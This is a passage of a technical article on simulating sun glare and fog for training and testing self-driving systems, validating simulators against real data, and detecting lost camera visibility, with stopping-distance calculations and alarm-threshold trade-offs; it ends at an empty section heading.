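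Glare is harder to add because the order of the calculations matters. An engineer should start from raw sensor values, spread the sun's light across the image the way the real lens and windscreen scatter it, and add it to the scene. The next steps are to apply the exposure, photon noise, saturation limit and image processing, in that order. An ordinary photograph is a poor starting point because its brightest areas have already saturated and the camera's image processor has already compressed the rest.

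A common shortcut is to blend white over the finished picture. In the earlier example of a 10,000-photon veil, noise hid the difference between road and car. Blending leaves out that noise, so the simulated road is always 10,100 photons and the car always 10,020. A network can learn to find the car from this difference, score very well in simulation and fail at sunset. Solid white boxes, like those Schmidt and colleagues pasted into images, remove too much, including faint traces that a good sensor would have kept.

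This method is especially practical for the stopped car in glare, because recordings of stopped cars are far more common in good light than in low sun. Engineers can add a low sun to the good-light recordings, in which the car's position is already known.

Changing the weather in a recording doesn't change how people drove, however. If the human driver held 100 km/h in clear air, an end-to-end model trained on the fogged version learns to hold 100 km/h in fog. The other drivers also behave as if the air were clear. The perception labels can be reused, but somebody has to correct the driving labels.

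### Building scenes in a game engine

Engineers build the road, the vehicles and the weather as three-dimensional models in a game engine, which renders what each camera would record. The engine stores the exact position of every object, so it can label a car that glare hides completely. It can also change one thing at a time. Once the models exist, a short script could produce the 625 versions of a stopped vehicle in glare counted earlier.

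Most of the effort goes into making those models. Developers have to build the truck, the tree on it and the swaying branches, and then program how the surrounding drivers react. They can only build cases that someone has thought of.

Tests on real images show that rendered training data can work. Sakaridis and colleagues cite a vehicle detector that performed better when trained only on a very large synthetic dataset than when trained on real street scenes. In *Semantic Understanding of Foggy Scenes with Purely Synthetic Data*, Hahner, Dai and colleagues (2019) rendered 25,000 foggy scenes. Networks trained with these scenes did better than earlier approaches on real fog in and around Zurich, and combining the scenes with previously used data improved the results further. The renderings were photo-realistic, so images from a faster, cruder game engine may not work as well. The tests also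 involved labeling ordinary streets in fog rather than detecting rare hazards.

A game engine's images differ from real ones in texture, light and sensor noise, and its traffic follows rules that a programmer wrote. A simulated driver who comes out of a tunnel into low sun, for example, brakes late only if somebody programmed that behaviour. Ghosh and colleagues argue that both of these domain gaps are larger in hand-made scenarios than in scenes recovered from real video. As with test-track data, the team also has to include rendered scenes of open roads, or a network may learn to recognise rendering instead of the car.

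### Turning dashcam footage into a drivable scene

Reconstruction starts from a real event, so nobody has to invent the scenario. But a recording shows the event only from where the camera was. If the simulated car brakes earlier or changes lanes, the simulator has to show the scene from a position the camera was never in.

Dash2Sim, the method behind the work-zone test described earlier, does this from ordinary dashcam videos. A single camera can't distinguish a street from a copy twice as large and twice as far away. Ghosh and colleagues solve this by matching the video frames with Google Street View panoramas taken near the dashcam's route. The panoramas' positions are known, so the matches give the car's path in metres. The software then detects the cones, barriers and vehicles, follows them through the video and places them in three dimensions. The lanes come from OpenStreetMap.

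In a test on nuScenes, the recovered path had a median position error of no more than 10 centimetres, but the whole scene could be 3 to 9 metres out of place on the map. An error that large is enough to put a car in the wrong lane, so the team needed a way to find bad reconstructions without inspecting thousands by hand.

The ROADWork4D benchmark consists of 4,244 scenes in 17 US cities, recovered from 4,375 videos. To check each scene, the team replays the human driver's recorded path in the simulator and scores it as if it were a planner's. None of the drivers in these videos caused an incident, so a poor score probably means that the path, the objects or the map is wrong. The 2,201 scenes that scored above 90 became the test set for planners.

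This check is clever and needs few resources, but it tends to reject the most interesting scenes. The simulator deducts points for hard braking, for passing close to another vehicle and for crossing into an oncoming lane, even when cones direct traffic there. A perfectly reconstructed near miss can therefore fail. Logs of difficult driving from a professionally equipped fleet scored only 85 in the same test, below the team's threshold. The check also can't be used on crash videos, because it can't distinguish a real collision from a reconstruction error.

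The benchmark's results indicate that planners did so badly in work zones mainly because of the temporary layout, not the other drivers. For the main results, the team counted a lane as drivable only if the human driver had used it. When they allowed any mapped lane, the best planner's score rose from 57.5 to 68.8, and the share of scenes in which it left the drivable area fell from 17.8 to 1.2 per cent. Removing all the moving traffic instead raised its score only to 62.2.

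Training on the reconstructed scenes also helped. PlanTF, the weakest learned planner, scored 17.7 before this training. After training on all 17 cities, it roughly matched a planner that had scored 24.0 without it, and training on just 10 cities produced most of that gain. Both scores are still very low. Ghosh and colleagues call it an open problem whether scores on their benchmark predict performance on the road.

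To test perception as well as planning, a simulator has to render the scene. A widely used technique, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded frames. With depth from Dash2Sim, renderings of frames withheld from the reconstruction scored 14 per cent better on one measure of visual similarity. The technique fails when the simulated car moves too far from the recorded route and reaches areas the camera never recorded.

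Reconstruction is currently a poor choice for simulating glare and fog. Dash2Sim's source videos show daytime driving in good weather, and the methods it combines are known to handle bad weather poorly. Glare also moves with the camera and depends on the lens. If a reconstruction included the white patch of glare as part of the street, the patch would stay in place over the road when the simulated car changed lanes. Reconstructing the scene in good light and adding the sun afterwards is probably better.

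### Generating sensor data with a world model

World models, introduced earlier as an aid to training, can also serve as simulators. They have learned from many hours of video what streets usually look like, so they need no hand-built objects and can show areas that no camera recorded, though some of what they generate may be wrong.

*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a model from the Chinese company Meituan that generates video for several camera views, with matching lidar scans. An engineer gives it the weather, a map, the car's movement and a description of each object. Each description includes a three-dimensional box, a category, a sample picture and a short text, so the engineer can specify what an object looks like as well as where it is.

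Training on about 40,000 ordinary ten-second sequences did not give reliable control over rare objects. The team's logs, which cover hundreds of thousands of hours, contained fewer than five clips of a truck hauling large trees. From behind, branches hide almost the whole truck. To teach the model this case, Cheng and colleagues:

1. made a small training set, half of it rare clips and half ordinary driving, so that the model would not forget ordinary streets;
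2. froze the original model and trained only small added components, called LoRA adapters, for a few hundred steps;
3. generated 500 ten-second clips with tree-hauling trucks in various scenes;
4. mixed these with 50,000 real clips and trained a detector on the result.

| Detector's training data | Tree-hauling trucks found | Score on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 real clips | 1.0% | 66.7 |
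| The same plus 500 generated clips | 69.7% | 66.8 |

After training with a very small amount of generated data, the detector found 69 of the 99 labelled truck boxes in the test set, up from one, and still detected ordinary objects as well as before. This is among the most direct evidence that generated data can fix a specific weakness.

The 99 boxes probably show only a handful of trucks, because so few real clips were available, and some may be the same trucks that the generator was trained on. If there were four trucks, and images of the same truck had a correlation of 0.5, the 99 boxes would provide about as much information as eight independent ones. The table doesn't report precision for the trucks, so it doesn't show how often the new detector mistakes a roadside tree for one, although the stable score on ordinary objects makes frequent mistakes unlikely. A comparison with a detector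 trained on repeated copies of the few real clips would show how much the generator contributed.

Generating the clips takes fairly little computing time. On eight powerful graphics processors, M4World's fast version produces 2.3 frames a second for six cameras and lidar at reduced resolution. At that speed, 500 clips at ten frames a second take about six hours, compared with about 20 hours at the higher resolution.

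World models typically fail by generating a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Cheng and colleagues had a vision-language model compare generated objects with the sample pictures they were supposed to match. It accepted 62.7 per cent of the generated objects as matches, compared with 87.0 per cent of objects in real video and 13.4 per cent of those from an earlier model that receives only boxes and categories.

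Such models could draw a stopped car in glare much too clearly because of how they get their training data. M4World's boxes come from automatic detections. If the detector missed cars hidden by glare, the generator learned that every box contains a visible car.

### What the companies have shown

The most detailed company account is Waymo's *The Waymo World Model* (2026), published on 6 February according to Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). The model builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind, and generates camera and lidar data. Waymo shows simulated drives past a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and behind a car with loose furniture on its roof. Engineers can use a text prompt to change the time of day or add fog. They can also turn a dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors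 would have recorded.

These demonstrations show that the model can produce plausible pictures of strange events. Waymo says it uses such simulations to prepare its cars, but the account includes no figure for how much they improved driving, either in other simulations or on real roads. "Foggy" also doesn't specify a visibility distance, so an engineer who needs fog with 50 metres of visibility would have to check whether the generated images match it.

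Accounts from other developers also give limited evidence of safer driving. Cheng and colleagues list Wayve's GAIA-2 among the models that let engineers control the layout, the weather and other road users. They criticise NVIDIA's OmniDreams for specifying a rare object only in the first frame, so engineers can't precisely control how it moves afterwards. That criticism comes from a competitor, and both descriptions concern control over the generated images, not safer driving. Tesla's replay of an old failure with a newer network, described earlier, shows an improvement but doesn't measure how often such improvements occur.

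Dashcam videos are hard to use with many driving models because most show only the view ahead, while the models need several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a project with several NVIDIA researchers, uses a generator that keeps the real front view and fills in the side and rear views. The team trained NVIDIA's driving model, Alpamayo R1, on the resulting videos and tested it in closed-loop simulation on rare events such as work zones and unusual vehicles.

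| Additional training data | Average driving score | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random plus rare events, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| Random plus rare events, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| As in the third row, plus converted Waymo videos | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Generated side views did nearly as well as real ones, so large collections of dashcam videos could be useful for training. Random recordings alone account for about 85 per cent of the rise from 0.534 to 0.748, although Liu and colleagues present the whole rise as the benefit of their generated data. The rare events added 0.032 with generated views and 0.048 with real ones.

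The collision figures are consistent with a total of only about 18 events, in which case 11.1 per cent would be two events. Adding converted Waymo videos improved the results for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones but worsened those for complex intersections, for which Liu and colleagues say the Waymo videos contain too few relevant examples. The test ran in a simulator that reconstructs its scenes, so it does not establish a gain on real roads.

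### The same scene with and without a hazard

A planner that drives into a simulated hazard may have failed to detect it, or may drive badly on that street anyway. *ExceptionDrive* distinguishes these cases by testing each planner on both the edited scenes described earlier and their originals. Luo and colleagues added a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface, and left the street, the light and the other traffic unchanged. The planner receives the same navigation command and history both times, so any change in its path comes from the edit.

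The team began with 17,850 combinations of scene and hazard and discarded most as unsuitable. A vision-language model then screened the edited images. People checked 168 of the images it had accepted and approved 163.

The edits shifted the planners' paths by 1.25 to 2.20 metres on average, mostly forwards or backwards, which suggests that the planners changed speed more than steering. Yet every planner still entered the hazard zone in most of the edited scenes. Impromptu VLA changed its path the most and entered the zone in 78.9 per cent of scenes, while ST-P3 changed its path by only 1.57 metres and entered it slightly less often. Some planners drove on almost as before, some moved in the wrong direction or not far enough, and some avoided the hazard but passed too close to it. Measuring only whether a planner reacted would have missed most of these failures.

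Two more measurements would make the pairs more informative. One is how often the path planned for the original scene crosses the same zone, since some planners may have avoided the hazard by luck. The other is how much the path moves after a harmless edit of similar size, such as adding a bush beside the road. If it moves as much as it did for the hazard, the planner is reacting to traces of the editing software.

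Testing a planner in glare requires four versions of each scene, with and without the sun and with and without the stopped car. If the planner fails to brake for the car in clear light, the sun isn't the main problem. If it brakes in clear light but not in glare, the engineer should compare the two glare images. If they differ only by noise inside the white patch, no planner can react to the car itself, and it should slow down in both scenes because the lane isn't visible. If the images differ clearly, the network received information about the car, and better training could help.

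### Can a generator show what it has hardly seen?

The main objection to generated data is that the model producing it has the same gaps as the driving system. If its training data includes only five tree-hauling trucks and no crashes, it can't reliably predict how a sixth truck would look or how a dangerous moment would end.

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, tests the second part directly. Recordings in ordinary driving datasets almost always end safely. The researchers took 100 dashcam videos that end in a crash and gave two existing world models, Vista and GEM, one frame from shortly before impact and the path the car then took, but no information about how the other vehicles would move. They also tested a new model trained on nuScenes and 6,194 clips of real crashes.

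| Generated videos that show a collision | Vista | GEM | Model trained on crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a second before a real crash | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| Ordinary clips from the accident dataset | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| Ordinary clips from nuScenes | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

The existing models generated videos without the crash. In one example, Vista made a crossing van disappear, while GEM stopped the car even though the car's specified path led into the van. In other videos, the car ahead sped up or kept the same distance. A planner that used such a model to compare its options would predict a safe outcome for a dangerous option.

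This strongly supports the objection, although the comparison somewhat favours the new model, which had trained on other videos from the same accident dataset. That dataset may have been unfamiliar to Vista and GEM. Some of the collisions they missed were in videos that froze or became incoherent, which reflects poor video generation more than a tendency to predict safe outcomes. The new model had not simply learned to associate footage from the accident dataset with crashes, since it had a low rate of false collisions on ordinary clips from that dataset.

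The researchers also tested whether better predictions lead to better choices. In 200 difficult scenes, two planners each proposed a path, and only one path was good. Choosing with Vista's predictions gave a driving score of 0.637, and choosing with the new model's gave 0.783. Perfect choices would have given 0.959. The researchers then recorded a dummy pedestrian crossing in front of a slowly driven research van. Once the dummy had started to cross, the new model's predictions favored braking in all 30 decisions, and Vista's in only 9. Before the dummy started to cross, the new model's predictions favored braking too early in 3 of 30 decisions. The recordings come from a real vehicle, but a person was driving, and the 30 decisions come from only six crossings.

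Defenders of world models reply that a generator can simulate an event even if that exact event isn't in its training data. It can combine elements that are in the data, and it can draw on general video, as Waymo says its model does with elephants. The experiments partly support this argument.

What a model has learned about the appearance of common objects seems to transfer well to rare ones. M4World had already learned to generate trucks and trees from ordinary driving footage. Fewer than five clips were enough to train it to generate trucks carrying trees, which it did not do reliably without them. Cheng and colleagues also replaced a bus with a tree-carrying truck in the first frame of a video and had the model continue it without special training, but they show this only as an example.

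Thousands of real crash videos, and a training method that gave extra weight to the areas around other road users, probably enabled the new Wisconsin model to generate crashes. General video knowledge was not enough, since Vista also started from a general video generator and its videos still left out nearly every collision. *OpenLongTail* keeps the real recording of the rare event and generates only the views to the sides, so it does not have to generate the event itself. Both projects took their information about the event from real footage recorded by others, which is a much safer source than generated video.

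A generative model should be able to combine low sun with a stopped car, since both are familiar. But the simulation also has to show accurately how faint the car becomes in the glare, and the finished images the model learns from may not show this. A physical calculation of the effect is more trustworthy than a learned one. A sensible simulator would therefore use a world model or a reconstruction for the street and traffic, and an optical model for the sun.

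Some teams now generate data that targets the driving system's weaknesses. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) describes a loop that finds gaps in a perception model, generates labelled videos to fill them, retrains the model and then looks for new gaps. This should waste less effort than generating videos at random. But the loop can fix only the gaps that its tests reveal, and if the tests are also generated, the perception model and the generator can share errors that the tests miss. The survey *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that gains on synthetic rare events may not reduce real-world risk, and notes that the field has no standard way to measure how realistic such events are or how they affect safety.

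### Checking a simulator against real data

Without such a standard, a team has to run its own check. The following procedure combines the better tests from the studies above and uses the stopped car in glare as an example.

1. **Set the purpose and the limits first.** A simulator can be good enough for training a detector and still be useless for estimating braking distances. The team should write down the largest acceptable error before it sees any results.

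2. **Put real cases aside.** Neither the generator nor the driving system may train on them, and no vehicle, place or day should appear on both sides. If the system detects the car in 70 per cent of 30 independent cases, the 95 per cent margin is about 16 percentage points either way, so small differences mean nothing.

3. **Compare the sensor values.** For glare, these are the share of saturated pixels, the noise and the contrast between car and road. In uniform fog, contrast should fall by the same fraction over every equal distance. With 100 metres of visibility it halves about every 23 metres. Generated fog that doesn't follow this pattern only looks like fog.

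4. **Build a simulated twin of each real case** and run the same driving system on both. The average gap is the detection rate in simulation minus the rate in reality. The team should also count the pairs in which the system detects the car in one version and misses it in the other. If the rate is 70 per cent in both but the results are unrelated, the average gap is zero and 42 per cent of the pairs still disagree. Such a simulator can't tell an engineer which cases are dangerous.

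5. **Train with and without the simulated data, and test on real data.** *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) judges its fog simulator this way, by comparing the original clear-weather network with the adapted one on real fog. The comparison needs two more versions, one with an equal number of extra ordinary recordings and one with repeated copies of the real rare clips. Otherwise the simulator gets credit for what any additional training would have achieved.

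6. **Check how events end.** Starting from the last seconds before real crashes and real near misses, the team counts how often the simulator turns a crash into an escape and how often it does the reverse.

7. **Look for new harm in ordinary driving.** Detection of common objects should not get worse, and needless braking should not increase. Even a false-collision rate of 1 per cent would matter if a car used the world model to decide when to brake. With one check per second, it would produce a false alarm about every 100 seconds.

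8. **Limit trust to the range tested, and repeat the check after changes.** A simulator that matches real glare with a clean windscreen and the sun 10 degrees above the horizon may be wrong for a dirty windscreen and a lower sun. A new camera, a new version of the generator or a new driving system can each change the domain gap.

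## Detecting lost visibility while driving, and what the car should do

Better training helps a network use whatever trace of a stopped car remains in the image. When glare has left no trace, the car needs degradation detection to recognize the loss of visibility so that it can adjust its driving. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's degradation detection gave no alert or gave one just before impact. To be useful, such a system has to determine how far ahead the car could detect an obstacle and whether the car could stop within that distance.

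### How fast a car can go when it sees 50 metres

Suppose a car travels at speed v, takes T seconds to start braking, and then slows at a metres per second squared. It needs this distance to stop:

d = v·T + v²/(2a)

At 65 mph (29 m/s) with a delay of 1.5 seconds and hard braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 44 metres before it brakes and 60 metres while braking, or 104 metres in all. Solving for v gives the highest speed at which it can still stop within a sight distance D:

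v = −aT + √(a²T² + 2aD)

The table applies this formula to the visibility distances of the three fogs that Panwar and colleagues simulated.

| Delay before braking | 165 m | 100 m | 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (automatic braking) | 100 mph | 76 mph | 52 mph |
| 1.5 s (attentive driver) | 87 mph | 63 mph | 40 mph |
| 2.5 s (driver who has to take over) | 75 mph | 53 mph | 32 mph |
| 4 s (slow takeover) | 62 mph | 42 mph | 24 mph |

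In the densest fog, a car that brakes by itself can drive at 52 mph (84 km/h), while one that relies on a person to take over in 2.5 seconds has to stay below 32 mph (51 km/h). At 65 mph, neither could stop in time. The car that brakes by itself would hit a stopped car at about 42 mph. The one that relies on a person would hit it at 65 mph, because it would reach it in 1.7 seconds, before the driver touched the brake.

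A warning given only once the obstacle appears is therefore useless at this speed. The car has to warn the driver when visibility drops, and even then it travels another 73 metres before a driver who needs 2.5 seconds responds. If it also starts slowing gently by itself, at 2 m/s², it reaches 52 mph in about three seconds. By the time the driver is ready, the car is close to a speed from which it could brake in time by itself.

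The speeds in the table are optimistic. Fog often leaves the road wet, and if the tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s², the limits of 52 and 32 mph fall to about 40 and 28. The table also assumes a detector that can find a car with only 5 per cent of its contrast left. A detector that needs 10 per cent would first find the car at 38 metres instead of 50.

Glare shortens the sight distance by whiting out part of the view. A car 1.8 metres wide fills 2 degrees of the view at about 52 metres, so a white patch 2 degrees across can hide it at any greater distance. Low sun on a clear evening can therefore limit a self-driving car's useful sight as much as dense fog does.

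### Measuring visibility in the image

The simplest check for glare counts saturated pixels in the part of the image where the road ahead should be. A count over the whole image would be misleading, because a bright sky can saturate many pixels without hiding anything, while a small saturated patch over the lane barely changes the count.

Low contrast is harder to interpret. A smooth grey road under an overcast sky has little contrast even in clear air, so a fog gauge has to compare the same object from several distances. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, do this with a stereo camera:

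1. Mapping software tracks fixed points in the scene and measures how far away each one is in every frame.
2. It records how the brightness of each point changes as the car approaches.
3. It searches for the fog density and fog brightness that together best explain all these changes, and updates the answer each time the car has moved at least 5 metres.

In synthetic fog with visibilities of 30 to 80 metres, estimates of fog density were typically off by 9 to 21 per cent, depending on the dataset. An older method was off by 66 to 84 per cent, and an improved version of it by 17 to 28 per cent.

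A 20 per cent error is still dangerous if the planner treats the estimate as exact. If the true visibility is 50 metres and the software underestimates the fog density by a fifth, it reports 62.5 metres, for which the formula allows 59 mph. A car travelling at that speed would brake automatically but still hit a stopped vehicle at about 30 mph. The planner should therefore use the lowest visibility within the estimate's margin of error.

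Ding and colleagues also recorded 43 minutes of driving in real fog. They had no measurement of the true visibility, so they could check only whether the estimates changed with how thick the fog looked. Their method's estimates did so more reliably than those of the older methods. In one synthetic scene with 30 metres of visibility, the software lost track of its fixed points, and the team left that result out of the averages. A car should instead treat lost tracking as an alarm. Tracking also gets worse when the vehicles around the car are moving at a similar speed, as in motorway traffic. The method assumes daylight and locally even fog, so it isn't suited to a dust plume.

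A network can instead learn to estimate visibility directly from pictures, but it needs training pictures with measured visibility. *Bridging the Gap Between Image Restoration and Navigational Safety in Hazy Conditions* (2026), a paper on shipping, attributes the poor performance of learned estimators in new surroundings to the shortage of such measurements. *AIR-VIEW* (2025), a dataset for aviation, cites a comparison of standard image networks in which the best was only 52 per cent accurate.

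### Training a network to recognise a blinded camera

It is easier to recognise that something is wrong than to measure a distance. In *VALISENS*, Wan, Keen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on raw camera images to recognise bad weather, lenses blocked by dirt, ice or condensation, and permanent faults in the image sensor. They combined public driving data with recordings from reliability tests, and produced the rarer faults themselves.

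The most accurate network reached 97.2 per cent accuracy and took 9.2 milliseconds per image. The team preferred another network, with 96.7 per cent accuracy, because it did better on datasets it had not trained on. Both accuracy figures come from stored images. Neither is broken down by condition, so they don't show how well the networks recognise sun glare.

In a separate road test, Wan and colleagues measured how a broken or partly covered lens affects an ordinary object detector. On a scale where 1 means no missed or false detections, the detector scored 0.74 with a clear lens, 0.59 with a broken one and 0.34 with a leaf over part of the lens. The drop is large, though each condition had only 50 to 60 samples.

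It would be simpler to use the confidence that a perception network already outputs. Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, tested whether that works. They added synthetic fog to 1,000 photographs in eight steps, marked one object in each with a red box, and asked five small vision-language models to choose its name from four options. In the thickest fog, four of the models did no better than guessing, but their average internal confidence was still between 0.68 and 0.84. Visibility had to fall at least six times further for confidence to drop halfway than for accuracy to do so.

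The models did much better when they could choose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". In fog, they began to choose this option slightly before their accuracy collapsed. When the option was the vaguer "I don't know", one model chose it too late. A driving network could be trained with a similar output for when the road is not visible. But the models in this test were not driving systems, and the distances depend on an estimated depth map.

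Fauzan and Surya also checked ImageNet-C, a widely used set of artificial fog corruptions. Its five severity levels corresponded to visibilities of 55 to 110 metres on their scale and changed the models' accuracy by less than 5 percentage points, but the models failed at about 12 to 16 metres. A manufacturer that tests its confidence alarm only on such a set might therefore miss the alarm's failure in thicker fog.

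Object detectors can fail with even less warning. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) examines drone detection in simulated fog. As the fog thickened, detections were lost because they fell below the confidence threshold, with the biggest losses in light to moderate fog. The remaining boxes were as well placed as before, so a monitor that checked only those boxes would miss the problem. The planner also can't determine from an empty list of detections whether the road is empty or hidden.

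### Checking against other sensors, the map and the training data

One way to tell them apart is to look for something known to be there. If the map shows a road sign and the camera first finds it at 60 metres instead of the usual 150, the car's sight distance is probably about 60 metres. The planner needs this distance, and the same method works for fog, glare and a dirty lens.

One missed sign is weak evidence of lost visibility, since a lorry may be blocking it or somebody may have removed it. But if the camera normally finds 95 per cent of mapped signs in time, and the misses are independent, it will miss three in a row by chance only about once in 8,000 sets of three. However, the camera may still find signs when it cannot see a car ahead. Signs are large and reflective, so the camera finds them further away than the shaded rear of a car, and they stand beside or above the lane, perhaps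 outside the glare. Lane markings lie where a car hidden by glare would be, so the furthest marking the camera can follow is a useful second check.

A car can also check for lost visibility by comparing its sensors. If radar repeatedly detects solid objects that the camera doesn't, the camera is probably blinded. However, this check works only when there is something to detect. On an empty road in glare, neither sensor detects anything, and the first mismatch may come from a stopped car ahead. The check can trigger emergency braking, but it often comes too late to prompt the driver to slow down beforehand.

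A car with only cameras can compare the outputs of several perception models and treat disagreement as a warning. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) takes this approach and found that fog density and the height of the sun were the most damaging weather settings. In one test, a parked vehicle partly hid a stop sign, and the models disagreed most when the sign was between about 26 and 11 metres away. A car at 30 mph with automatic braking needs roughly 20 metres to stop, so much of that disagreement came too late for the car to stop at the sign. The models may also agree when they all receive the same saturated pixels, which would give no warning.

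Detectors of unfamiliar input, such as the density method of Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann, compare the current image with the training data, so they can miss poor visibility that is familiar. If the training data contain plenty of fog and glare, these detectors won't flag either, even though visibility may be only 50 metres. They are useful for a first snowfall or a strange object, but they can't replace a measure of visibility.

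### Choosing the alarm threshold

Most of these methods produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be before the car reacts. The table illustrates this choice with invented detection rates. It covers a hypothetical 10,000 minutes of driving, or about 167 hours, with poor visibility in 1 minute out of 100.

| Threshold | Poor minutes caught | Poor minutes missed | False alarms | Time between false alarms |
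|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: catches 99%, wrongly flags 10% | 99 | 1 | 990 | 10 minutes |
| Medium: catches 97%, wrongly flags 3% | 97 | 3 | 297 | 34 minutes |
| High: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 80 | 20 | 10 | 17 hours |

The medium setting resembles a classifier with 97 per cent accuracy, and three out of four of its alarms are false, so drivers would soon ignore it. The high setting gives few enough false alarms for drivers to tolerate, but it misses a fifth of the minutes when the camera can't see properly.

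Requiring several alarms in a row removes some false alarms but delays the response. At ten checks a second, waiting for five in a row takes half a second, during which a car at 65 mph travels 15 metres. This also removes fewer false alarms than a calculation that treats each frame's errors as independent suggests, because the same shadow can cause a false alarm in every frame.

The right threshold depends on what the car does when it crosses it. Let p be the probability that the road ahead isn't visible, F the harm of a needless response, and M the harm of failing to respond when the road really isn't visible. Responding is worthwhile if p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, which means

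p > F / (F + M)

If failing to respond is 100 times as harmful as responding needlessly, the car should respond once the probability of lost visibility reaches about 1 per cent. If it is only twice as harmful, the threshold is 33 per cent. Easing off the accelerator can therefore have a low threshold, but hard braking in traffic needs a much higher one, and a car that used the same threshold for both would either brake too often or ease off too rarely.

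*ICanC* (2025) describes a system that switches on a light to help a vehicle's camera in the dark. Only 57 per cent of its alarms were correct, which the paper describes as acceptable because switching on a light needlessly has hardly any consequences. The paper also describes the recall of 73 per cent as acceptable, but this is harder to defend, because if false alarms do so little harm, a lower alarm threshold would have been better. The percentages are consistent with a test of just 35 cases, in which the system missed 3 of 11 dangers.

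Better information can reduce both kinds of error at once. *Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (2026) tested a robot whose depth measurements produced phantom obstacles in glare. In severe glare, it made 6.84 emergency stops every 10 metres and completed 28.6 per cent of its runs. When the software gave less weight to measurements rated as unreliable, the robot made 0.85 stops every 10 metres and completed 91.4 per cent of its runs. A car using this method would have to mark the area covered by those measurements as unknown, because marking it as free could lead the car to drive into an obstacle hidden by the glare.

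### A checklist for judging a detector

The quantities that NHTSA requested from Tesla in July 2026 could be used to judge any company's detector. The agency's definition of reduced visibility excludes conditions that the car can overcome by itself, such as ordinary rain with the wipers on or darkness with the headlights on.

| Ask for | Why it matters | A bad sign |
|---|---|---|
| Time from when the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it | The car covers 29 m every second at 65 mph | An average without the slowest cases |
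| Time from recognition to alert | It comes on top of the driver's own delay | The alert waits until the camera is fully blinded |
| Time from alert to disengagement | The driver needs it to take over | It is shorter than a slow driver needs |
| Braking or steering before disengagement | Slowing early gives the driver more time | The car holds its speed |
| Correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences, for each condition | One overall figure hides the rare conditions | Only "accuracy" is available |
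| The threshold, and every change to it | A higher threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses | The company counted only the false alarms |
| Training, validation and test examples of fog, glare and dust | The system may hardly have seen one of them | Many images from a few drives |
| Conditions the system can't recognise | Drivers and planners have to allow for them | "None" |

If the car takes 1 second to recognise that it has lost visibility and another half second to alert the driver, and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 116 metres at 65 mph before the driver brakes, and 177 metres before it stops. If the system disengages 1 second after the alert, nobody controls the car for the next 1.5 seconds, or 44 metres.

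Counts for each condition matter because test sets contain so little glare. If glare makes up 2 per cent of the test images, a detector that misses all of it can still be 98 per cent accurate. NHTSA also asked for ten randomly chosen training examples of every condition that triggers the alarm. This easy check would quickly show whether, for example, many of the "fog" images really show a dirty windscreen. Another question was whether drivers can swipe the alert away.

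Outsiders can't yet fill in this list for Tesla. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

### Alert, slow down, hand over, stop or stay parked

| Response | With driver assistance | In a driverless car |
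|---|---|---|
| Alert | Useful if the driver has time to act | Does nothing to control the car |
| Slow down | Gives the driver time to take over | The main response |
| Hand over | Works if the driver is ready and can see better than the camera | Impossible without a driver |
| Stop safely | The fallback if the driver doesn't respond | The final fallback |
| Refuse to start | The person drives in the same conditions without help | The passenger waits or travels another way |

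In simulator experiments, the average driver typically takes over within two to three seconds, but some drivers need several times as long. A system designed around the average would give slower drivers too little time. A driver who has put a hand on the wheel also may not have understood the situation yet. In the table of speeds above, a driver who needs 4 seconds in dense fog is safe only up to 24 mph.

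Handing control to the driver helps more in glare than in fog, because in glare the driver may see better than the camera. In fog the driver sees hardly any further than the camera does, so if the car hands over at 65 mph, the driver can't handle the situation at that speed either. The car should slow down before handing over, or at least while alerting the driver.

Takeover times also depend on how strictly the car makes people pay attention. Tesla began rolling out version 15 of FSD in November 2026. According to the release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), driver monitoring now works more often when the driver wears a hat or sunglasses. That is useful in low sun. Monitoring has also become less strict, according to the notes, in the driver profiles for higher speeds, where the car travels farthest during each second of inattention.

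According to the notes, speed handling in bad weather has also improved, which would be the right kind of response, but they include no figures for it. Their main claim is a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla hasn't defined a critical intervention or the baseline for the comparison.

The same article reports that Tesla expects the first customers' cars to join its Robotaxi service around the second quarter of 2027. A car that joins will no longer have a driver to respond to its alerts. Remote staff are only a partial substitute, because they see the road through the same blinded cameras.

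The operator of a driverless fleet has options that a single driver lacks. It knows the position of the sun for every road and minute of the year, so it can send cars another way while the sun is low. A car that meets a fog bank can warn the others, and the operator can keep cars parked until the fog clears. These measures cost money and leave passengers waiting, and they don't help a car that is already on the motorway when visibility drops.

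### The risk of being struck from behind

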